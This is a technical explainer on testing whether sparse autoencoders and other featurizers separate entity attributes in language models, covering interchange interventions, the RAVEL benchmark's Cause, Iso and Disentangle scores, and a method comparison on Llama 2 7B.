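# Testing Whether Sparse Autoencoders Separate the Attributes of an Entity

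## Neurons, sparse autoencoders and activation swaps

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the numbers it computes between input and output. One of its standing problems is how to separate the attributes of an entity. A language model that completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" will usually also complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". While the model processes the word "Paris", both attributes must be represented somewhere in its internal state. Researchers would like to find the part of that state that carries the continent and change it, so that the first completion becomes "Asia" while the second stays "French".

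*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this task, and other teams have since extended the idea to newer models and methods. Much of the later interest has been in sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break a model's internal state into nameable pieces. The results have been disappointing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, found that these pieces were no more useful than the raw numbers the autoencoders took as input.

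### Hidden vectors and neurons

The models in these tests are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden vector. Llama 2 7B, the model Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and hidden vectors with 4,096 entries.

Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The running total is called the residual stream. The outputs of both kinds of sublayer (attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) have to pass through it, so Huang and colleagues treat it as a bottleneck and look for attributes there. They take the hidden vector at the last token of the entity's name, where the model has probably gathered most of the information it will use about the entity. For "Paris", they use the vector at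 the token "is".

In these benchmarks, a neuron is one entry of a hidden vector. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any single dimension, whether or not a non-linear function comes before it, as does *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers reserve it for the hidden units inside MLP layers, as in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Such a unit adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). It can therefore write to many entries at once, and each entry of the residual stream mixes the output of many units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons, meaning MLP units, make as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. This finding does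 not settle how well single entries of the residual stream would do.

Neurons of both sorts can be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Polysemantic neurons can arise from nothing more than the choice of axes. Suppose that a hidden vector has only two entries, and that the model stores a city's country along the direction (1, 1) and its language along (1, −1). Write $c$ for the country value and $\ell$ for the language value. Then

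$$h = c\,(1,1) + \ell\,(1,-1) = (c+\ell,\; c-\ell).$$

The first neuron holds the sum of the two values and the second holds their difference, so each responds to both attributes. No information is lost, because half the sum of the two activations is $c$ and half their difference is $\ell$. The two directions are also at right angles, so anyone who knows the right rotation can undo the mixing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same geometry, a 45° rotation, to show that polysemanticity depends on the coordinate system.

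Superposition is harder to undo. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to represent more concepts than that. Some directions then overlap, so a reading along one also picks up traces of the others. After studying small trained networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this explains polysemantic neurons. The concepts can still be recovered as long as few are active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, each at 120° to the other two. If only the first concept is active, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three concepts are active with equal strength, they sum to the zero vector, and their strength can't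 be recovered.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an image model that much of the early work relied on. The dispute matters less for attribute tests, because even without superposition, a rotation is enough to make single neurons poor tools for isolating country and language.

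### Sparse autoencoders

When the directions are unknown, one can try to learn them from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on many hidden vectors from a model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, turns a hidden vector $h$ into a longer list of activations $f$. The second half, the decoder, turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat h$:

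$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent: it has an activation $f_i$, which varies with the input, and a decoder direction, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which does not. Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

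$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity; Huang and colleagues write the loss with both terms weighted equally. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues describe, the decoder directions have length one. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

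SAEs vary widely in how many latents they have per entry of the input vector. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on vectors of 4,096 entries, or four latents per entry. Marks and colleagues used 64 latents per entry for the very small model Pythia-70M and eight per entry for Gemma 2 2B.

The dictionary never reconstructs $h$ perfectly, and the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$, may contain information that the model uses.

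Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept. If hidden vectors are sums of a few directions out of many, a dictionary that reproduces them with few active latents might contain those directions. But the loss measures only accuracy and sparsity, and the sparsity term can favor merging attributes that occur together. Take two directions at right angles, each of length one, that are always active together with strength 1. Two separate latents add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty, while one latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same sum with an activation of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Texts that mention a French city tend to involve both France and the French language, so the sparsity term somewhat favors keeping the two in one latent.

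In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated SAE latents from Pythia-70M as significantly more interpretable than its neurons. But such ratings can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent can also have an excellent description, such as "active on text about France", even if the model's answer about France doesn't depend on it.

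Probes and causal tests differ in the same way. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from hidden vectors. Its success shows that the information can be read out of the vectors, but not that the model uses it. In a causal test, researchers change the part of the vector that supposedly carries the attribute and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

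### Interchange interventions

The causal test in RAVEL and its successors is the interchange intervention, a form of what many researchers call activation patching. It needs two prompts, a base whose run the experimenter alters and a source that supplies the new values. With "Paris is in the continent of" as the base and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the source and save the hidden vector at the last token of "Tokyo", at some chosen layer.
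2. Run the model on the base as far as the same layer, and take the hidden vector at the last token of "Paris".
3. Convert both vectors to new coordinates, overwrite some of the Paris coordinates with the Tokyo ones, and convert back.
4. Put the altered vector in place, let the run continue, and read off the next token.

If the model now outputs "Asia", the overwritten coordinates encode the continent, or at least enough of it to change the answer. The experimenter then repeats the swap with "People in Paris speak" as the base, where the output should still be "French". RAVEL's Cause score measures success at changing the target attribute, and its Iso score measures success at leaving the other attributes unchanged.

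The conversion in step 3 is the work of a featurizer, written $\mathcal F$: a map from a hidden vector to new coordinates, with an inverse or approximate inverse $\mathcal F^{-1}$ that maps back. The coordinates chosen for swapping make up the feature. Let $m$ be a list with a 1 for every coordinate in the feature and a 0 for every other, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication entry by entry. The altered vector is then

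$$\tilde h = \mathcal F^{-1}\big(m \odot \mathcal F(h_{\text{source}}) + (1-m)\odot \mathcal F(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

If $\mathcal F$ leaves the vector unchanged, the coordinates are neurons. If $\mathcal F$ is a rotation, they are directions in the hidden space, and if it is an SAE's encoder, they are latents. A feature may contain one coordinate or hundreds. Some methods keep the featurizer fixed and train a binary mask to choose $m$, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions from examples of successful swaps.

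The two-entry model shows how the choice of coordinates affects a swap. Let the base vector be (3, 1) and the source vector (0, 2). Country is half the sum of the entries and language is half their difference, so the base has country value 2 and language value 1, and the source has country value 1 and language value −1. Replacing only the base's country value with the source's should give country 1 and language 1.

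| Intervention on the base | Resulting vector | Country value | Language value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Swap the first neuron | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Swap the second neuron | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Swap both neurons | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Swap the country direction | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Set the country direction to zero | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the first neuron changes both attributes but sets neither to the source's value. Swapping both neurons transfers the country and the language from the source. Only the swap along (1, 1) changes the country without changing the language.

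*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network small enough to follow such a swap through to the output. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the input pair by 20° to give the values of two hidden neurons, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). It then adds the two values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output to "true". Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating again gives (0.60, 1.28) and a result of 0.08, which is "true". An experimenter who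 tried swapping only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not keep its two inputs separate.

Experimenters could also disturb a feature by zeroing it or adding noise. Huang and colleagues object that most values a hidden vector could be given never arise from any input, so the model's response to them is a poor guide to what the feature ordinarily does. In the last row of the table, the country value is 0. If real countries have values such as 1 and 2, then 0 belongs to no country, and a strange output after that intervention would be hard to interpret. A swap uses values from a real input, though the resulting mixture of Paris and Tokyo may still be a vector that no prompt would produce. A swap also allows a more definite prediction. Swapping in Tokyo's continent should produce "Asia", whereas after zeroing the continent we can predict only that "Europe" becomes less likely.

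When the featurizer is an SAE, its reconstruction error also affects the result. Activations cannot be negative, so the two-entry model needs three latents, one along (1, 1) for country and one each along (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the two signs of the language value. (These directions do not have length one, which keeps the numbers round.) The base then has activations 2, 1, 0 and the source 1, 0, 1. Copying the source's first activation into the base gives 1, 1, 0, which decodes to (2, 0), as the rotation did. Suppose the sparsity penalty has shrunk every activation by a tenth. Even without a swap, the SAE reconstructs the base as (2.7, 0.9) instead of (3, 1). After the swap the vector is (1.8, 0), and the language value has fallen from 1 to 0.9. Adding the base's error, (0.3, 0.1), restores the language value to 1 but makes the country value 1.1 instead of 1, because the error contains a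 tenth of the base's country value.

Rotations, unlike SAEs, have no reconstruction loss. Huang and colleagues, who decode without adding the error back, warn that the larger this loss, the less faithful the SAE is to the model under study. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the performance of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B on a simple grammar task when they removed the residual-stream error terms from their analysis. An SAE can therefore score badly on an attribute test even if its latents separate the attributes well, because its reconstruction differs from the vector the model computed.

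## The RAVEL test: changing one attribute and keeping the rest (2024)

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models") to repeat the Paris–Tokyo swap over thousands of entities and score the results. The tester supplies a featurizer and chooses the coordinates for each attribute. The benchmark includes the prompts and the correct answer after each swap.

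### Entities, attributes and prompts

The dataset covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. Paris, for example, has the values Europe (continent), France (country), French (language), 49 (latitude), 2 (longitude) and Europe/Paris (time zone). In the table below, the number after each attribute is how many distinct values it takes. The last column gives the part of the dataset that Huang and colleagues used for Llama 2 7B.

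| Entity type | Attributes (distinct values) | Entities | Prompt templates | Entities / templates for Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | continent (6), country (158), language (159), latitude (122), longitude (317), time zone (267) | 3,552 | 150 | 800 / 90 |
| Nobel laureate | field (7), award year (118), birth year (145), country of birth (81), gender (4) | 928 | 100 | 600 / 60 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular (986 each) | 986 | 60 | 600 / 40 |
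| Physical object | category (29), color (12), size (4), texture (2) | 563 | 60 | 400 / 40 |
| Occupation | duty (650), gender bias (9), industry (280), work location (128) | 799 | 50 | 400 / 30 |

The values are words that a model might output, so gender has four values ("his", "her", "male" and "female"). The values for an object's size are units from millimeters to kilometers.

An attribute prompt mentions an entity and leads the model to state one of its attributes, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Some are plain sentences. Others imitate JSON, a common data format, because the model's training data may have included many such facts in that form. Some start with a worked example, such as "Toronto is in Canada". An entity prompt mentions the entity without prompting for any attribute, and Huang and colleagues took these from Wikipedia. Either kind can be the source of a swap, but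 the base has to be an attribute prompt so that there is an answer to check.

One item in the code that Huang and colleagues published has the base text "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the source text "in what is now southern Vancouver". The expected answer is "Canada" if the swap should change the country and "Japan" if it shouldn't. The source text doesn't mention Canada, and its next word is "Island", so if the swap produces "Canada", that answer must come from information about Vancouver stored in the model.

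A feature should also work on cases not used to find it, so Huang and colleagues hold out data in two ways. In the Entity setting, they split the entities, with half for training and a quarter each for development and testing, and use the same templates throughout. A feature that fits only certain cities will fail this test. In the Context setting, they split the templates in the same proportions and keep the entities the same, so a feature that fits only certain wordings will fail.

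The Entity setting is much harder for a probe. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on vectors from layer 7 of Llama 2 7B. The probes were at least 99% accurate for every attribute on held-out templates, but on held-out entities they were 96% accurate for continent, 78% for country, 13% for longitude and 0% for a verb's past tense. A classifier can't predict the past tense of a new verb, because each verb has its own past tense and the new one never occurs in training. A swap does not have this limitation in principle, because it copies whatever value the source vector contains.

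A swap can show where a model stores a fact only if the model has that fact, so Huang and colleagues narrowed the dataset for each model to facts it usually gets right. For Llama 2 7B, they ranked entities by the model's accuracy over all templates, ranked templates by its accuracy over all entities, and kept the best of each. They accepted a latitude or longitude within 2 degrees of the true value, and they judged open-ended answers, such as definitions of verbs, by hand. This left 2,800 entities, on which average accuracy ranged from 94.3% for laureates and physical objects to 97.1% for cities. For cities, there were about 15,000 test swaps in the Entity setting and 33,000 in the Context setting.

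The filter biases the test toward well-known entities. It should also help with place names that several cities share. For example, the dataset card on Hugging Face lists an Alexandria in Egypt and another in Minnesota, and a prompt that gives only the name doesn't indicate which one is meant. Filtering leaves very few entities when the model is weak. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, gave GPT-2 Small five worked examples in each prompt and still kept only 40 cities, after also dropping every name longer than one token.

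### One swap, several questions

Suppose a tester has used the training data to find a feature for country and now tests it with Paris as the base entity and Tokyo as the source. The tester makes the same swap in several prompts, each with a different question about Paris.

| Question about Paris | Answer with no swap | Right answer after the country swap | Answer if everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|
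| Which country? | France | Japan | Japan |
| Which continent? | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| Which language? | French | French | Japanese |

The right answer is the source's value if the question is about the target attribute, and the base's value otherwise. With continent as the target, the right answers in the table would be France, Asia and French. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with Albert Einstein and Marie Curie. The base prompt is about Einstein's field of study, and the source prompt mentions Curie. The right answer is "chemistry" if the target is the field of study and "physics" if the target is the year of birth.

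### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Write $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$, so that $A_E$ is "France" if $A$ is country and $E$ is Paris. Let $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ be the model's output on the base prompt $x$ when the tester sets feature $F$ to its value on the source prompt $x'$. The base prompt is about $E$ and the source prompt is about another entity, $E'$. The Cause score is the share of test items on which the target attribute changes to the source's value:

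$$\mathrm{Cause}(A,F) = \Pr\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x_A, x') = A_{E'}\,\big],$$

where $x_A$ is a prompt that asks for attribute $A$ of $E$. The Iso score is the share of items on which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes. If the entity type has $n$ attributes, then

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A,F) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x_B, x') = B_E\,\big].$$

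The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A,F) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A,F) + \mathrm{Iso}(A,F)\big].$$

Huang and colleagues average this over the attributes of each entity type, and then over the five types.

Because Iso is an average, the score depends on how many attributes the tester checks. A country feature that always sets the country correctly, always changes the language too, and never disturbs a city's other four attributes would get an Iso score of 4/5 and a Disentangle score of 0.9. If the tester checked only country, continent and language, the same feature would get an Iso score of 1/2 and a Disentangle score of 0.75. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, and the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues both use this smaller set for cities.

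A method can get a Disentangle score of 50% without separating any attributes. If the tester changes nothing, the model still answers "France", so Cause is 0. It also keeps all its other answers, so Iso is 1 and the average is 0.5. If the tester replaces the whole vector and every attribute moves to Tokyo's value, Cause is 1, Iso is 0 and the average is again 0.5. A swap that moves all attributes together on a fraction $p$ of the items, and none of them on the rest, has a Cause of $p$ and an Iso of $1-p$, which also average 0.5.

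Rearranging the definition gives

$$2 \times \mathrm{Disentangle} - 1 = \mathrm{Cause} - (1 - \mathrm{Iso}).$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the swap sets the target correctly, minus the rate at which it changes the other attributes. A Disentangle score of 60% means a gap of 20 percentage points. A feature with a Cause of 20% and an Iso of 100%, which rarely changes anything, gets the same score as one with a Cause of 100% and an Iso of 20%, which changes nearly everything. Someone who wants to edit one fact safely needs the two separate scores to tell these features apart.

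Huang and colleagues found cases close to both extremes when they tested held-out entities. Their binary mask over neurons for the size of objects did almost nothing, with a Cause of 2.0% and an Iso of 98.0%, but its Disentangle score was 50.0%. Their feature for laureates' gender, built from principal components (the directions along which the hidden vectors vary most), had a Cause of 81.0% and an Iso of 4.3%, for a Disentangle score of about 43%.

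Scores below 50% are possible because the model may give an answer that belongs to neither entity. Huang and colleagues tried replacing the whole hidden vector, whatever the target, and got 40.5% in the Entity setting and 39.5% in the Context setting. If every answer had been either the base's value or the source's, Cause and Iso would have added up to 100% on average. They added up to about 80%, so roughly one answer in five matched neither. This may be because the swap replaces the vector at only one token. When a name has several tokens, the earlier ones still hold information about the base entity.

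### Pairs that share a value

The arithmetic so far assumes that the base and the source differ on every attribute. But Paris and Berlin are both in Europe, so the right answer after a continent swap between them is still "Europe", and leaving the vector unchanged gives that answer. If a fraction $s$ of the Cause items are like this, an unchanged vector has a Cause of $s$ and a Disentangle score of $(1+s)/2$. A complete swap also scores higher, because its Iso rises from 0 to the rate at which pairs share values on the other attributes.

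Huang and colleagues' definitions allow pairs in which both entities have the same value for the attribute, but their results suggest that the test data contain few of them, at least among the Cause items. Object size has four values, so two objects chosen at random will have the same size at least a quarter of the time. The mask for size left 98% of the other answers intact, and it should have left the size answers intact too. For same-size pairs, those intact answers would have counted as correct, giving a Cause score of 25% or more. The score was 2.0%, so Huang and colleagues probably removed nearly all of those pairs.

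Other versions of the test appear to keep pairs that share the same value for the target attribute. Chaudhary and Geiger form 1,600 swaps per target from their 40 cities, which is probably every ordered pair (40 × 40), including each city with itself. With at most six continents, at least a sixth of those pairs must share a continent, so an untouched vector would score at least 58% when continent is the target. They plot the score of an empty intervention with their results, so readers can see how much a method adds.

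Muratore and Mathis (*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026) measured such baselines on Mueller and colleagues' version of RAVEL, where half the items ask about the target attribute. They swapped random subspaces in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over layers, the two models scored 61% and 62% for continent, 50% and 51% for country, and 55% and 56% for language. If the random swaps mostly left the answers unchanged, the formula above implies that 22–24% of pairs have the same continent, 0–2% the same country and 10–12% the same language. This pattern makes sense because there are few continents and many countries, and many countries share a language such as English or Spanish. Replacing the whole vector gave average scores between 45% and 53%.

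The meaning of a 62% continent score therefore depends on the version of the test. If the original test leaves out shared pairs, 62% is 12 points above the score of an unchanged vector. In the version that Muratore and Mathis tested, a random subspace scores just as high.

### Attributes that depend on one another

A feature gets a high Iso score by leaving every other attribute unchanged, but some attributes of a city can't sensibly change by themselves. Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country entails its continent. Its time zone is a good guide to its country but doesn't entail it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both are numbers from the same range.

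The most obvious problem is that some attributes entail others. After a perfect country swap from Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, and no city is in both. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which applies the test to a new kind of SAE, explains the test with a milder example, in which the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. That combination would be strange but possible.

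Choosing different pairs of cities doesn't help. Let $k(c)$ be the continent of country $c$. A swap that replaces the base's country $c$ with the source's country $c'$ should produce the answers $c'$ and $k(c)$, which are consistent only if $k(c') = k(c)$. But then both cities are on the same continent, and even swapping the whole vector gives the right continent. So the continent question can distinguish a precise swap from a crude one only when the two required answers contradict each other. Making continent the target leads to the same problem, because a city whose continent is changed to Asia can't still be in France.

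The labels seem to assign each country a single continent, even though Russia and Turkey each lie on two. This holds for every country in the sample rows on Hugging Face. Amursk, in Russia's Far East, has the continent Europe and the time zone Asia/Vladivostok, while Ankara has the continent Asia and the time zone Europe/Istanbul.

A test of how a model stores facts can reasonably aim to make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, even though that is geographically impossible. Suppose that, once the model has processed "Paris", the hidden vector contains separate values for the country and the continent. Overwriting the country will leave the continent unchanged, so the model will give conflicting answers, which the procedure does not require it to reconcile. But if the vector contains only the country, and later layers work out the continent from it, a perfect country swap will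 also change the continent to "Asia". The Iso score will then drop, even though the tester found exactly the right part of the vector and there was no separate continent value to protect.

Both arrangements are plausible, and which one holds may differ from model to model. In GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger found linear subspaces that change the country and preserve the continent, or the reverse, with more than 90% accuracy on each. This suggests that that model's early layers hold the two separately.

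People who edit a model's knowledge usually want related facts to change too. If they move a city to another country, they want the model to revise its continent as well. RippleEdits and MQuAKE, two benchmarks for knowledge editing, check whether the consequences of an edit follow. An intervention that changed the continent along with the country would do well on such a check but lose points in RAVEL. Huang and colleagues note that those benchmarks consider entailment between attributes, while RAVEL is about separating them.

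Country and language make a fairer test, because some swaps produce a plausible city and also show whether the other attribute changed. Appenzell is a German-speaking town in Switzerland, so swapping its country into Paris should give a French-speaking city in Switzerland, of which there are several. The Hugging Face rows list Gujarati as the language of Ahmedabad and Marathi as the language of Amravati, both in India, so a tester can also change the language without contradicting the country. But a swap between a Brazilian city and a Portuguese one can't show whether the language stayed the same, because people speak Portuguese in both.

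Most pairs of cities, like Paris and Tokyo, lead to combinations that appear rarely or never in the model's training data. RAVEL's scores average over all pairs, so scoring the realistic combinations separately would help to show whether a failure comes from the feature or from the strangeness of the combination. Mueller and colleagues warn more generally that careless sampling of pairs for swaps can leave out crucial cases. Correlation also affects how testers find features. If French mostly goes with France in the training data, a subspace that carries the language will help to produce the right country, so a method that looks only for a change of country is likely to include it.

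Latitude and longitude are a problem because both answers are short numbers and the model has to keep track of which is which, not because of contradiction or strong correlation. Changing a feature that holds digits for either question would change both answers. Time zones and continents have a similar problem, because time zone names usually begin with a continent. Swapping the continent from "Europe" to "Asia" may also change the first word of "Europe/Paris", even if the model's representation of the local time stays the same.

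Huang and colleagues had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but they separated language from continent. The same pairs were difficult for all five of their supervised methods. They accept that two attributes may be inseparable in a given model, in which case no feature can score 1 on both Cause and Iso. They would count evidence of this as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge. They add that the method that separates attributes best can still score highest on a benchmark, as long as the methods are faithful to the model.

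The point about ranking is well supported, because all methods face the same unknown ceiling. But a low score alone doesn't show that two attributes are inseparable, since the method may be at fault. When Huang and colleagues trained features only to change the target attribute, continent seemed to be entangled with every other attribute of a city. Most of that effect disappeared once they also trained the features to leave the other attributes unchanged. Agreement among five methods is better evidence, but all five select neurons or linear directions in the vector at a single token, and a different kind of featurizer might separate attributes that they can't.

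## The first comparison of methods, on Llama 2 7B (2024)

Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2 7B with seven methods for finding a feature. Every method changes the hidden vector at the last token of the entity's name, in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. They differ in the coordinates they use and in how they choose which ones to swap.

### How each method finds its feature

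Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the hidden vector a new set of axes. The first axis points in the direction in which the training vectors vary most, and each later axis points in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. PCA does not use the attributes, so the tester must still find which of the 4,096 axes encode a given attribute, such as language. Huang and colleagues did this by training a linear classifier to predict the language from the coordinates along all the axes, with an L1 penalty that drives many of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. The axes whose weights stayed above a small threshold made up the feature.

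They picked SAE latents in the same way. For each entity type, they sampled 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that each mentioned an entity from the training set. They ran Llama on these sentences and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the hidden vectors from the place where they would later make the swap. An L1 classifier then chose the latents for each attribute, and a stronger penalty made the feature smaller. Finding the PCA axes and SAE latents requires no labels, but training the classifier that chooses among them requires, for example, the language of every training city. Huang and colleagues nonetheless list PCA and the SAE as unsupervised methods.

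A relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) uses the same labels to learn a subspace, meaning all the vectors that one can build from some set of $k$ directions. Let $W$ be a matrix with $k$ rows, each a direction of length one at right angles to the others. Then $W^\top W h$ is the part of $h$ inside the subspace, and $(I - W^\top W)h$ is the part outside it. Training pits a classifier with weights $\theta$ against the choice of subspace:

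$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{W}\,\sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top (I-W^\top W)\,h_x,\; A_{E_x}\big).$$

Here $h_x$ is the hidden vector for prompt $x$, and $A_{E_x}$ is the right value of the attribute for the entity in that prompt. CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right value. The classifier is trained to predict the attribute from the part of $h_x$ outside the subspace, while $W$ is trained to make those predictions fail. If this works, the subspace contains all the information about the attribute that a linear classifier could use. As with any probe, this may include information that Llama doesn't use, since the training involves no swaps.

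The other four methods do learn from altered runs. Differential binary masking (DBM) keeps the neurons as its coordinates and trains one number $a_i$ for each of them. The altered vector is

$$\tilde h = (1-m)\odot h_{\text{base}} + m\odot h_{\text{source}}, \qquad m_i = \sigma(a_i/T),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Values between 0 and 1 blend the base's neuron with the source's, which lets training adjust the mask in small steps. During training the temperature $T$ falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$, and this pushes each value toward 0 or 1. With $a_i = 0.01$, for example, the mask value is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ at the start and $\sigma(10) \approx 0.99995$ by the time $T$ reaches 0.001. The loss is

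$$\mathcal L_{\text{DBM}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F,x_A,x'),\,A_{E'}\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when Llama gives a high probability to the source's value after the swap. The second term discourages large masks, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.001 worked best. Llama's weights stay fixed.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains on the same kind of swap but learns directions instead of choosing neurons. Before DAS, researchers had to match concepts to sets of neurons by brute-force search, which Geiger and colleagues replaced with gradient descent. Huang and colleagues save computation by training only the $k$ directions that make up the feature, instead of a full rotation of the space. With $W$ defined as before, the altered vector and the loss are

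$$\tilde h = (I-W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{Cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F,x_A,x'),\,A_{E'}\big).$$

In the two-entry model from the first section, the country direction is $W = (1,1)/\sqrt 2$. The part of the base (3, 1) orthogonal to this direction is (1, −1), and the part of the source (0, 2) along it is (1, 1). They add up to (2, 0), the vector that changed the country and kept the language.

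DAS doesn't learn the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes the search for that number as manual and introduces a variant that learns it. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions and kept the number that scored best on the development data, as they did for RLAP.

DBM and DAS train only for Cause. Nothing in the loss discourages a feature that moves the language along with the country. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second kind of training example, in which the prompt asks about some other attribute $B$ and the right answer is the base's value:

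$$\mathcal L_{\text{Disentangle}} = \mathcal L_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F,x_B,x'),\,B_E\big).$$

For a city, each of the five other attributes has a weight of one fifth in the added term. The multi-task versions of the two methods, MDBM and MDAS, train on this loss. MDBM generally did better without a sparsity penalty, because the added term already keeps the mask small.

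The SAE took the least compute to train. Once the hidden vectors were on disk, a pass over 100,000 of them took about 100 seconds, because SAE training doesn't involve running Llama. DAS with 128 directions took about 50 seconds for every 1,000 swaps.

### Overall scores

The table gives the Disentangle score as a percentage, averaged over the five entity types. In the Entity setting the test entities are new, and in the Context setting the test prompts are new.

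| Method | Coordinates | Basis for choosing the feature | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Principal components | Classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Latents | Classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | Learned directions | Adversarial classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Neurons | Swaps, Cause only | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | Neurons | Swaps, Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
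| DAS | Learned directions | Swaps, Cause only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Learned directions | Swaps, Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Leaving the vector unchanged should give a Disentangle score of about 48%, with a Cause near 0 and an Iso of about 95%, because Llama's own answers are right 95.4% of the time, averaged over the five entity types. This is an estimate, since Huang and colleagues did not report such a baseline, and it assumes that few pairs of entities share the target value. The SAE scores 48.6% in the Entity setting, less than a point above this baseline, and 46.8% in the Context setting, about a point below it. RLAP also does not score clearly above the baseline on new entities. PCA scores about as low as replacing the whole vector.

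Each result comes from a single test run, so the difference of a fifth of a point between the SAE and RLAP is not meaningful. The gaps between neurons and learned directions are larger and have a clearer cause, because DBM and DAS train for the same outcome on the same swaps and differ mainly in that DBM uses neurons and DAS uses learned directions. DAS scores 4.3 points higher on new entities and 7.5 points higher on new prompts. With the multi-task loss, the advantage of learned directions grows to 6.4 and 11.7 points. As in the two-entry model, Llama's attributes are easier to separate along directions that combine neurons.

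With 128 directions, DAS trains more than 500,000 parameters, while a mask over neurons trains 4,096. Testing on unseen entities guards against simple memorization, but Sun and colleagues take seriously the concern that any method this powerful might inject new information into the model.

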